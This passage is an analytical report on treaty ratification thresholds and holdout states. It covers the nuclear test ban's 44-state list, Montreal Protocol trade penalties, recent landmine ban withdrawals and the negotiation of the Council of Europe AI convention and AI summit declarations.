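### How India got onto the list

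Negotiations on the test ban began in the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. Most delegations left the ratification threshold until last, because it had been settled easily at the end of the chemical weapons talks. Australia suggested requiring any 60 ratifications, and Japan suggested 30. The United States wanted all five recognised nuclear powers to ratify. Britain, China and Russia also insisted on ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes and, as non-members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had not given up the right to test.

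Britain was the most outspoken of the three. It reasoned that Pakistan would sign if it knew that the treaty could not take effect without India, and that India would then hate being the only state outside. Britain was wrong about Pakistan, which voted for the treaty but then refused to sign it until its regional situation changed. Diplomats understood this to mean until India signed.

Several governments proposed ways to keep a list without giving each state on it a permanent veto. The United States proposed that states that had ratified could meet after two years and waive the requirement. Australia borrowed from the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which lets each ratifying state waive the conditions for itself. On 20 June 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, suggested that after five years 75 ratifications should normally be enough.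 Under his plan, a state that had ratified but still felt unsafe could have delayed its own obligations. Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan rejected his plan at once, and few others thought it worth pursuing so late.

Ramaker's draft of 28 May listed the 37 states that would host the most important monitoring stations. India responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations. That evening the British ambassador, Michael Weston, reportedly told his Indian counterpart, Arundhati Ghose, that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook". She replied that India was no longer a colony. Two days later Ramaker presented a new list of 44 states that were members of the conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. This list included India, whose withdrawal of its stations would have removed it from the old one.

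Ramaker defined the 44 states to exclude Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to threaten not to ratify. But the negotiators accepted the same danger from a government that had already announced it would not sign.

It isn't clear that Britain and Russia would have walked away without this clause. A former American official told Johnson about a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the conference missed its deadline. If the memo existed, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India. Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon at the end of June. Britain then told Weston to be more flexible, but Ramaker had already declared the negotiations over.

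### India loses the vote and keeps the veto

India also objected that the text allowed the nuclear powers to go on improving their weapons in laboratories and on computers, and that it set no date for disarmament, which India wanted within ten years. India probably wanted to remain free to test its own weapons as well. Its prime minister had authorised nuclear tests that May, but his government fell after 12 days, before it could carry them out.

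So India was unlikely to sign under any threshold, but it might have let others go ahead. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, an article in The Strategist, argues that until negotiators inserted the clause, India had promised not to veto the treaty. In *Statement Re*, his report to parliament as foreign minister, Gujral (1996) said India had always warned that it would oppose any wording that placed an obligation on it "directly or indirectly". Ramaker put on record that the clause did not affect any state's right to refuse. This was legally correct, but the clause would still leave India to take the blame for holding up everyone else. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia, had warned in early June that if India was unlikely to join, requiring it to do so was "self defeating".

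In August India, supported by Iran, refused to let the conference adopt the text or even send a report on the talks to the General Assembly. On 22 August the Belgian ambassador, during a speech of thanks, asked the conference to issue the draft as an official document, and the president agreed before anyone could object. A few hours later Australia asked the Assembly to take up the treaty. Its resolution had 127 sponsors, more than two-thirds of the members, which ended any hope of amending the text.

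The UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) records 158 votes in favour, 3 against (India, Bhutan and Libya) and 5 abstentions. Ghose told the Assembly that as long as the clause remained, "this Treaty will never enter into force". India had lost its veto over the adoption of the text, but the text allowed India and 43 other states each to block the treaty's entry into force.

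### Nine states still missing

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44 on the list, according to a factsheet from the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

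The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and remains a signatory, but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Because the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify, a government on the list gains little by going first and can point to another that has not ratified. In 2009 Johnson urged China not to wait for the United States.

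Even so, the treaty has achieved a lot although it binds no state. More than 90 percent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. The network has detected every test that North Korea has declared. States have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and no state is known to have tested since North Korea in 2017.

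The treaty only partly explains the decline in nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992, before negotiations began, and the older nuclear powers could by then replace much of their testing with computer models. The timing of China's decision to stop is better evidence of the treaty's effect. China tested on 29 July 1996, as the talks resumed for the last time, and began a moratorium the next day.

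Inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site because the treaty is not in force. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". In November the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, warned that one test could set off a "domino effect", as Sputnik reported. The treaty's monitoring network is also under financial pressure, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

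A lower threshold would not have solved the problem at Lop Nur. If any 60 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have taken effect years ago, but inspectors would have no right to enter China unless China had ratified it. The treaty would mostly bind countries that had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The test ban's list of required ratifiers did more damage by removing the penalty for staying out. In 1997 American senators faced a chemical weapons treaty that was about to take effect without the United States, but in 1999 they could reject the test ban knowing that it could not take effect without American ratification. The CTBTO also sends its monitoring data to every signatory, so China, Russia and the United States get most of what the treaty offers without ratifying it.

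Johnson concludes that a treaty that takes effect early draws holdouts in better than legal coercion does. France and China, which later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, support her conclusion, but India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out for more than half a century. Taking effect early gives holdouts a treaty to join, but members may also need to put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

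### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. When the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the chemicals. China and India had not joined.

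The Montreal Protocol penalized free riding. Article 4 required members to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties within a year. A 1990 amendment also banned exports to them, and members later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that showed they were obeying the limits anyway could be exempted, so the restrictions targeted a state's conduct rather than its refusal to sign.

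The earlier ten-state example of free riding shows how such a penalty works with a threshold. In that example, each state lost a net 6 by giving up its weapon, and the treaty stopped at three members. Now suppose that members also cut some trade with outsiders, and that the member and the outsider each lose 3 for every link broken.

| Other states already in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
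|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 for the weapon + 18 in lost trade = 24 | 9 in lost trade |
| 5 | 6 + 12 = 18 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 27 |

A state is better off joining only once six others have. If the treaty takes effect only at the seventh ratification, the first six states risk nothing by ratifying early, because they have no duties until then. Once the seventh ratifies, the other three have good reason to follow. With all ten inside, members have no one left to penalize, so no state loses any trade.

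Real countries differ in their importance as trading partners, so a share of consumption made more sense for ozone than a count of countries. Eleven small countries that used few CFCs could not have put much pressure on anyone, unlike members with two-thirds of the market.

Trade limits alone might have looked like bullying to poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The protocol gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person ten extra years to meet its limits. China and India thought this was not enough, because they would still have to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover those costs, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the UN has now ratified the protocol.

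It's hard to know how much of this the trade limits achieved. Substitutes turned out to be cheaper than companies had feared, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The fund also arrived at about the same time as the trade limits. But together, the fund and the trade limits made joining affordable for holdouts and gave them a reason not to wait.

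### Which weapons trade limits can reach

A trade penalty works if outsiders need members' goods or want to sell to members. It suits chemical weapons well because factories make ink, plastics and pesticides from some of the same chemicals. From April 2000, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention stopped trading a listed group of these chemicals with non-parties. American chemical companies, which would have lost sales if the United States stayed out, had lobbied for ratification.

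Nuclear reactors and fuel fit too, though the suppliers weakened this penalty when they exempted India in 2008.

Members of the landmine treaty would find it hard to use trade to put pressure on holdouts. Russia, China and India can make their own mines, which are too cheap and simple for a supplier's refusal to matter much. Members could refuse to trade other goods with them, but that would hurt many members more than it hurt China. Pressure is even harder to apply over conventional arms, because the biggest holdout from the Arms Trade Treaty is also the largest exporter, and many members depend on it for their defence. It is also difficult to apply over nuclear testing, because a state with a bomb can test it at home without foreign supplies.

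### Choosing a threshold

Before naming a state in the threshold, negotiators should ask what happens to the early members if that state never joins.

A state that stays out of a treaty often does little harm to its members. Portugal is no less safe giving up its landmines because India keeps its own, so the mine ban needed only 40 ratifications to take effect. Sometimes, though, an outsider can undo the members' work or take their business, as a large CFC producer could have done. The outsider's size then matters more than which state it is, so it is better to set the threshold as a share of the regulated activity.

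An outsider is hardest to handle when it makes restraint dangerous for a particular member, as India does for Pakistan. A list of required ratifiers protects Pakistan by holding up all the other members. In 1996 some delegations suggested that a worried state could ratify on the condition that the treaty would not bind it until a named rival had also ratified. Nobody formally proposed this, but it would have protected Pakistan without giving India a veto. Early members could also have left if events threatened their supreme interests, because the treaty allows withdrawal on those grounds with six months' notice (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

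Requiring ratification by named states is reasonable if the treaty would be pointless or dangerous for nearly everyone without them, and much safer if they have already agreed to it. The three states named in 1963 and 1968 had led the drafting of those treaties. By this test, the 1996 negotiators had a case for naming the five recognised nuclear powers, since none of them would be likely to refrain from testing for long if another resumed. The treaty would still not be in force with that shorter list, but it would be three ratifications short instead of nine.

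## What treaties do to outsiders, and why members leave

Supporters of a treaty without the major powers do not expect those powers to sign, but argue that it will still change what outsiders do, because a widely banned weapon carries a stigma. The mine ban, in force since March 1999, is the longest test of this claim, and campaigners have reported every year since then on who makes, sells, stores and lays mines. Outsiders can also influence members. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

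### What outsiders have done since 1999

Most of the table comes from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), which counted 31 states outside the ban. Campaigners who want the ban to succeed compile this yearly record, but it lists breaches by members as well as mine use by outsiders.

| Conduct | Signs of restraint by outsiders | Signs of the opposite |
|---|---|---|
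| Production | Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines | Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam have not promised to stop for good |
| Transfers | Governments no longer trade mines openly on any scale | The United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and Iran advertised some for export |
| Stockpiles | In 2014 the United States promised to destroy mines it did not need in Korea | It has since dropped the promise |
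| Use | Only Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea laid new mines in 2024 and 2025 | Myanmar has laid them every year since 1999, and Russia has laid them across much of Ukraine |

More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines at some time, and only 12 are now listed as possible producers. But most of the states that stopped are treaty members, which have to stop, so outsiders that stopped are better evidence of stigma. The most important of these is the United States, which had made no anti-personnel mines since 1997, according to a 2014 review in Just Security, a law and policy journal.

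The trade in mines has shrunk even more, though much of the decline came before the ban. The United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, and China announced limits on its exports in 1996, the year the CCW's members agreed on their mine protocol. The weaker treaty, which included China, therefore deserves part of the credit.

It is harder to explain why some armies stopped laying mines. India and Pakistan both mined their border in 2001 and 2002, but neither army appears among the recent users. They may have become more reluctant to use mines, or they may not have spent months mobilised against each other since. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the 2026 edition of the record, lists the same four outsiders as users, along with Ukraine, which is a member. All five were at war or guarding a border they considered hostile.

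Outsiders have also almost stopped joining the ban. No state joined between December 2017 and March 2025, and only the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined since.

### Stigma or loss of interest

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that treaties can influence states that stay out of them. He studied the mine ban and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, neither of which China, Russia or the United States has joined. In his account, a treaty with many members changes what governments in general consider acceptable. Outsiders have to deal with those members, so they start to justify their conduct by the treaty's standards and sometimes change it.

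The rival explanation is that armies had already lost interest in mines, so members gave up something they hardly wanted and outsiders held back because mines were no longer much use to them. Several armed forces have described mines this way. The commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said in January 2024 that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". He added that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that soldiers have to watch a minefield day and night, even in peacetime. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not see mines as a critical capability. Both countries were then members, so their officers also had a reason to play down the value of a weapon they were not allowed to use.

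The two explanations are hard to separate because, if Petrova is right, campaigners helped persuade officers that mines had little use. But the explanations predict different things. If armies had merely lost interest, outsiders would have no need to describe their policies in the treaty's language. If stigma were strong, governments would hold back even when mines looked useful again. The United States is the best case for testing both predictions.

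### American policy since 1997

| Date | President | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | Clinton | Rejects the ban, but aims to stop using anti-personnel mines everywhere by 2006 |
| February 2004 | George W. Bush | Gives up the aim of joining, and promises to stop using mines that do not self-destruct after 2010 |
| June and September 2014 | Obama | Ends production and purchases, limits use to the Korean Peninsula, and aims to join the ban eventually |
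| January 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere if a senior commander decides they are needed |
| June 2022 | Biden | Brings back the limit to Korea |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Sends anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump | Removes the geographic limit again |

Since 2014, American landmine policy has changed each time the presidency has changed parties, but the country's practice has changed much less. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States made no new mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country to clear them. During that time it fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq with mines in its stockpile. Obama's ban on production changed little, as its supporters admitted. Senator Patrick Leahy, the treaty's main advocate in Congress, said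 the ban made official what had been "informal fact for a decade and a half".

The wording of the more restrictive policies supports Bower. The Stimson Center records that the Obama administration promised that, outside Korea, it would not help or encourage other countries to do what the ban forbids. Biden's 2022 policy restored that promise in the treaty's own words, "assist, encourage, or induce". A government that had merely lost interest in mines would not need to promise this.

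Two years later the same administration gave mines to Ukraine, a member of the ban. It called the transfer a limited exception and did not say which types it sent or how many. The transfer ended a 32-year halt on exports. American officials had apparently decided that mines would help Ukraine slow Russian infantry, and neither the political cost of breaking with the treaty nor any stigma attached to mines stopped them.

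The Trump administration has argued in both terms that mines still have military value. In 2020 the Department of Defense based its new rules partly on a study it had completed in 2018. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* criticised those rules for allowing use wherever commanders thought it necessary. On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, replaced Biden's policy with a memo arguing that mines let a smaller force delay and channel a larger one. The memo ordered a new policy within 90 days. Under its interim rules, the military may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work.

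The interim rules still bar American forces from using mines that stay live indefinitely. Every mine must be able to destroy itself within 30 days of being laid and must have a back-up feature that disables it. The memo cites the CCW's 1996 protocol as the law the United States must follow, and in some respects it goes beyond that protocol. It does not mention the mine ban.

The United States refused the strict mine ban, which has shaped its policy only under presidents who liked the treaty's aims. The modest protocol it joined still sets a minimum standard under a president who has no sympathy for the ban. The protocol was easy to keep, since American scatterable mines already met its standard in 1996. But its limits have survived three changes of party in the White House, which makes it one of the better arguments for including a holdout on light terms.

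### Five members leave

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban on 18 March 2025. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Belarus is itself a member of the ban. Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that his country also planned to leave, though he said it faced no immediate military threat. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland.

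Until shortly before the ministers recommended withdrawal, the military advice had been to stay. Latvia's forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and opposed leaving. In December 2024, three months before the recommendation, the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that an assessment made with outside experts had found no need to withdraw. All five countries had also regularly voted for the UN resolution supporting the ban and had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine.

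The change may have happened because the ministers wanted to keep options open, which is a lower standard than military need, and because some officers had changed their minds about how useful mines were. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that the Ukrainians had told Finland about types of mine and their effect on the fighting, and that this was one reason for leaving. The war in Ukraine had made mines look more valuable, an effect that the models of treaty bargaining leave out.

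Finland's army wants a million mines from Finnish manufacturers, for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Some would explode when someone steps on them. Others would be tube mines, which soldiers fix above ground, for example to a tree, and which are triggered by a tripwire. Mikkonen says the army will not lay live mines in peacetime and will know where to clear them after a war. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, cites Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, as saying that Poland plans to acquire nearly 15 million mines from its own industry. Lithuania also intends to produce mines.

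Members of the mine ban have together destroyed about 55 million mines since 1999. If Finland and Poland, both former members, carry out their plans, they will together have built up a stock equal to more than a quarter of that number.

The ban still makes this slower and harder. Mikkonen says Finland is buying at home partly because most of its partners remain members and cannot make or sell mines, which leaves it few foreign suppliers. The United States, South Korea and Israel are among the few arms suppliers it has dealt with that are outside the treaty. Finland destroyed its old mines after joining in 2012, and production of new ones will begin two years after it leaves. But Mikkonen thinks the Baltic states and Poland might be interested in Finnish mines. If they buy them, the departures will have created a new supplier in Europe, and leaving will be easier for the next member that considers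 it.

Other members did little to penalise the five countries for leaving. At least 22 expressed concern, including Canada, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, which are allies of all five. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members recorded their "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor called the public reaction "relatively muted". Governments that rely on the same alliance for their defence were unlikely to punish the countries most exposed to Russia. All 27 EU countries had belonged to the ban, and 22 still do. Among the 32 NATO countries, the number of members has fallen from 31 to 26.

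Lithuania had left the cluster munitions ban on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the ministers' statement. It gave a similar reason and was the first country to leave either treaty. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but leaving restored its right to acquire them or to have allies use them in its defence without legal complications. No other member has left the ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined it.

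### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

Ukraine could not leave the mine ban in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the state is at war. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. General treaty law allows a state to suspend some agreements after a fundamental change of circumstances, but members of the mine ban promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a pause during a war.

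The other members rejected the suspension in December 2025. They recorded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, which had not attended, to keep working with them. They did not impose a penalty.

Ukraine was already in breach of the treaty. It missed its June 2010 deadline to destroy its stockpile and still has mines left. It has also accepted American mines, and Ukrainian companies and individuals appear to be making more. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine is still investigating claims that its forces used mines around Izium in 2022. Evidence that Ukrainian forces use mines grew in 2024 and 2025, though nobody outside those forces knows on what scale.

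In 1997 the Oslo conference refused the American request for a right to withdraw when attacked. Ukraine is the kind of case the Americans had in mind. Its forces have used mines anyway, but it is still legally bound, so after the war it will have to destroy its stocks and clear its land. Meanwhile a member is openly breaking the treaty and the others can do nothing about it, which may weaken the ban more than a lawful exit would have. Refusing the right to leave still seems better on balance, because that right would excuse a state from the ban just when it is most likely to use mines.

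### What the casualty figures can show

Campaigners counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. This was 10 percent more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) from MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the total.

New use certainly did, but new production by the departing states probably did not, since the first withdrawals took effect four days before the end of the year and Finland will not make mines until 2028.

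The total includes unexploded shells, bombs and other remnants of war as well as mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's breakdown by device for 2024 shows how much this affects the total.

| What killed or injured people in 2024 | Casualties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines set off by the victim | 2,077 | 33% |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% |
| Everything else, including anti-vehicle mines, other explosive remnants and unidentified devices | 2,662 | 42% |

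Only a quarter of the casualties came from factory-made antipersonnel mines, which governments used to stockpile by the million. Casualties from these mines had tripled since 2020 and were the highest since 2011, so they are a better sign of trouble for the ban than the overall total. The treaty also covers improvised mines that a person sets off, but armed groups make most of them and cannot join the treaty. In 2024 and 2025, such groups used mines in ten member states, most of them in Africa.

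Cluster munition casualties are counted separately, and MAG (2026) reports at least 1,063 in 2025, an increase of nearly 240 percent. The two totals shouldn't be added together, because casualties from submunitions left in the ground can be counted in both.

Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria had 1,602, so two states outside the ban accounted for half the world's total. Syria's number rose by 587 from 2024, and the world's rose by 650. Most of the increase therefore came from a country where civilians were returning home after a war, to land that was already contaminated. Myanmar, where soldiers and rebels are still laying mines, had slightly fewer casualties than in 2024.

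Some members also have many casualties. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) lists seven other countries with more than 100 casualties, all of them members: Afghanistan, Colombia, Nigeria, Palestine, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen. Old minefields and armed groups can injure many people even where the government fully obeys the treaty. The counts are uncertain. Nigeria's was 296 in this data but 577 in its government's report, which seems to include people hit by air strikes and artillery.

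So the figures cannot show whether the ban works or whether the withdrawals have killed anyone yet. A proper test would track factory-made mines over time and compare similar wars fought by members and by outsiders. There have probably been too few such wars for that comparison.

### Would Russia's membership have kept the others in?

The five states left because of Russia. Whether the governments in Oslo should have tried harder to include it depends on the terms on which it would have joined.

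Russia only observed the final talks, and delegates there did not expect it to sign any clear ban. The best guide to what it might have accepted is the CCW protocol of the year before, which gave it a long delay for its older mines and let it keep and make as many as it liked. Even the United States, with more modern mines and a stronger economy, had wanted a deferral, and Russia would hardly have asked for less. It had a long land border and, in the 1990s, a weak army, so it would probably have wanted to keep mines to defend its own territory.

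A ban with that exception would have done little for Finland or Poland. Russia would have kept its mines, and its neighbours could have claimed the same exception. They might have remained members on paper while owning millions of mines. Russia was already bound by the lighter rules of the CCW protocol, and those did not stop it from mining large parts of Ukraine.

If Russia had instead accepted the full ban, it would have had to destroy its stockpile within four years, and even with its large arms industry it would have needed time to replace the mines. Ukraine might then have faced fewer of them in 2022. But Russia broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and in 2023 it revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban. A government willing to do both would probably have made mines again once its army needed them.

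More importantly, the five governments were responding mainly to the threat of a Russian invasion, not to Russian mines, and they wanted mines of their own to slow an invasion down. After February 2022, they would have feared Russia almost as much if it had no mines. Arms control can sometimes remove the reason to want a weapon, as when neighbours both give up nuclear weapons. But these governments wanted mines because of the size and conduct of Russia's army, which the treaty did not cover, so no version of the mine ban could have removed that reason.

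The withdrawals show that members may leave a ban when they feel threatened by a neighbour outside it, but not every threatened member does. Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in both bans. Lebanon joined the mine ban in May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict. Ukraine waited until 2025 to declare its suspension, eleven years after Russia first seized part of its territory.

The exceptions may have had more to lose by rejecting the ban. Norway hosted the talks that finished the mine ban and those that began the work on cluster munitions, so leaving would mean disowning its work. Lebanon has lived with mines and unexploded submunitions for decades. By contrast, Finland and Poland were among the last European countries to join, both in 2012, and now have the largest known plans to buy mines. Stigma seems to work best on governments that helped to create it or whose people have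 suffered from the weapon, and neither is true of the major powers.

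## How reluctant states have shaped agreements on AI

Governments have made several agreements on AI, nearly all of them non-binding declarations. The exception is a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union (EU). The convention requires countries that join to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its history so far resembles that of the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States asked for weaker wording, got most of it, signed, and has not ratified.

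### The Council of Europe talks

Only members of the Council of Europe could vote on its AI treaty. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists 11 other states that took part in the talks: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia, the Holy See, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. China, India and Russia were absent.

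The United States had this influence without a vote because European governments wanted its signature. At least eight EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide membership than about an ambitious text. They could accept a loose convention because the EU was writing its own law, the AI Act, which would apply to them either way.

That law also caused the first delay. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments had given them a mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023.

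The main dispute was over private companies, which build most advanced AI. American negotiators would accept binding rules for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf, but not for other companies. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies, so the delegation had little authority to promise more. It wanted the convention to cover a state's companies only if that state opted in, while the Commission wanted them covered unless the state opted out.

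Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States had pushed from the first day to leave companies out of the convention, and that governments moved the drafting into closed sessions partly to keep their positions private. Officials told Hoxtell that leaks had been complicating the talks. The negotiations stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign if the convention applied to companies.

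### Four versions of the text

The table compares the Council of Europe's January *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), its July *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) and the final text (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Version | Private companies | National security and defence | Bans on particular uses |
|---|---|---|---|
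| January 2023 | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Defence excluded | States must make a moratorium or ban possible |
| July 2023 | Covered, with no distinction from public bodies | Exceptions to the principles where a state's law already allows them | States must set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban |
| December 2023 | Three rival options, two of which cover companies in the main rule | Four rival exemptions for security, and a proposal to exclude defence | The same duty, in square brackets |
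| Final, 2024 | States must "address risks and impacts" by applying the convention or by "other appropriate measures" | Security optional, defence excluded | States must "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban |

This decline is less steep than it looks, because the committee had never agreed to the early drafts. Its chair and secretariat wrote them as a basis for talks, and the July article on scope carried an asterisk to show that delegations had not yet discussed it. The January draft was also soft in areas such as health, housing and employment, where it only called for AI systems to comply with laws that already applied to companies.

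Companies do not seem to have been worried. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part. Company attendance fell considerably after the July draft, even though that draft still covered them. According to Hoxtell, companies had realised that the convention would set principles for governments to interpret and create no direct duties for business.

The December options are better evidence of what the Americans won, because they record positions governments actually held. The final wording is closest to the option that gave companies a separate and vaguer rule. In return, the Commission got a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, still called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged members to apply the whole convention to companies when they ratified.

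The final text also omits the January draft's right to have a human review certain decisions and the December draft's bracketed article protecting whistleblowers. Hoxtell's account does not link either omission to a particular state.

### The exception that Europe wanted

The United States and the EU swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover security uses of AI. They argued that governments that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds, and that the rule would keep out states such as China that would not accept it. EU governments, which had just removed military and security uses from the AI Act, gave the Commission no mandate to include them in the convention, and the United States conceded.

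Governments on both sides also resisted rules for research. The convention does not apply to systems still in development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Rules on company laboratories, secret services and armies were each unacceptable to at least one government, so the only firm common duty covers AI that public authorities use in ordinary government. The convention does little to address dangerous advanced systems, though they were never its main subject.

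### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed the convention, but none had ratified it by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The database lists 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the Council's 19 members outside the EU, and five of the 11 states from outside the Council that had joined the talks. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the convention under President Trump.

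The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The January draft required six, including four from members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

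The concession on companies weakened the convention less than the word "overriding" weakened the Arms Trade Treaty, because it lets states accept different duties. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A reluctant state could therefore join on light terms without loosening the terms for others, as Gilligan's model predicts. But the EU will meet its promise through the AI Act, so the convention adds little to what European companies must already do. The convention does not cover American companies, which build many of the strongest systems.

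A stricter text might have lost five signatures, none of which has so far bound a state. It would also have needed support from EU governments that preferred a looser one, so the Americans were not the only obstacle. The main drawback of the compromise will come later, if states with no AI law of their own join and choose the lighter option because it is available.

The final clauses give reluctant members more power than the compromise on companies does. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so if the United States ratified, it could block any tightening of the common rules. States can partly make up for this by strengthening their own declarations on companies, which they can do at any time, though they can also weaken them.

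A country that took no part in drafting the convention, such as China, can join only after the convention takes effect, and only with the unanimous consent of its parties. PACE nonetheless described the convention as open to all states worldwide.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The United Kingdom invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged the government to withdraw the invitation, but a Chinese vice-minister attended and China endorsed the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed a statement on testing new models.

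Later hosts also published texts for governments to endorse. None of the texts in the table is binding.

| Text | What it contains | Who endorsed it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI, and a promise to cooperate | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | A role for governments in testing models before and after release | Ten countries and the EU | China |
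| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work towards defining the point at which a model's risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI, with very little on severe risks | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary projects on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | |

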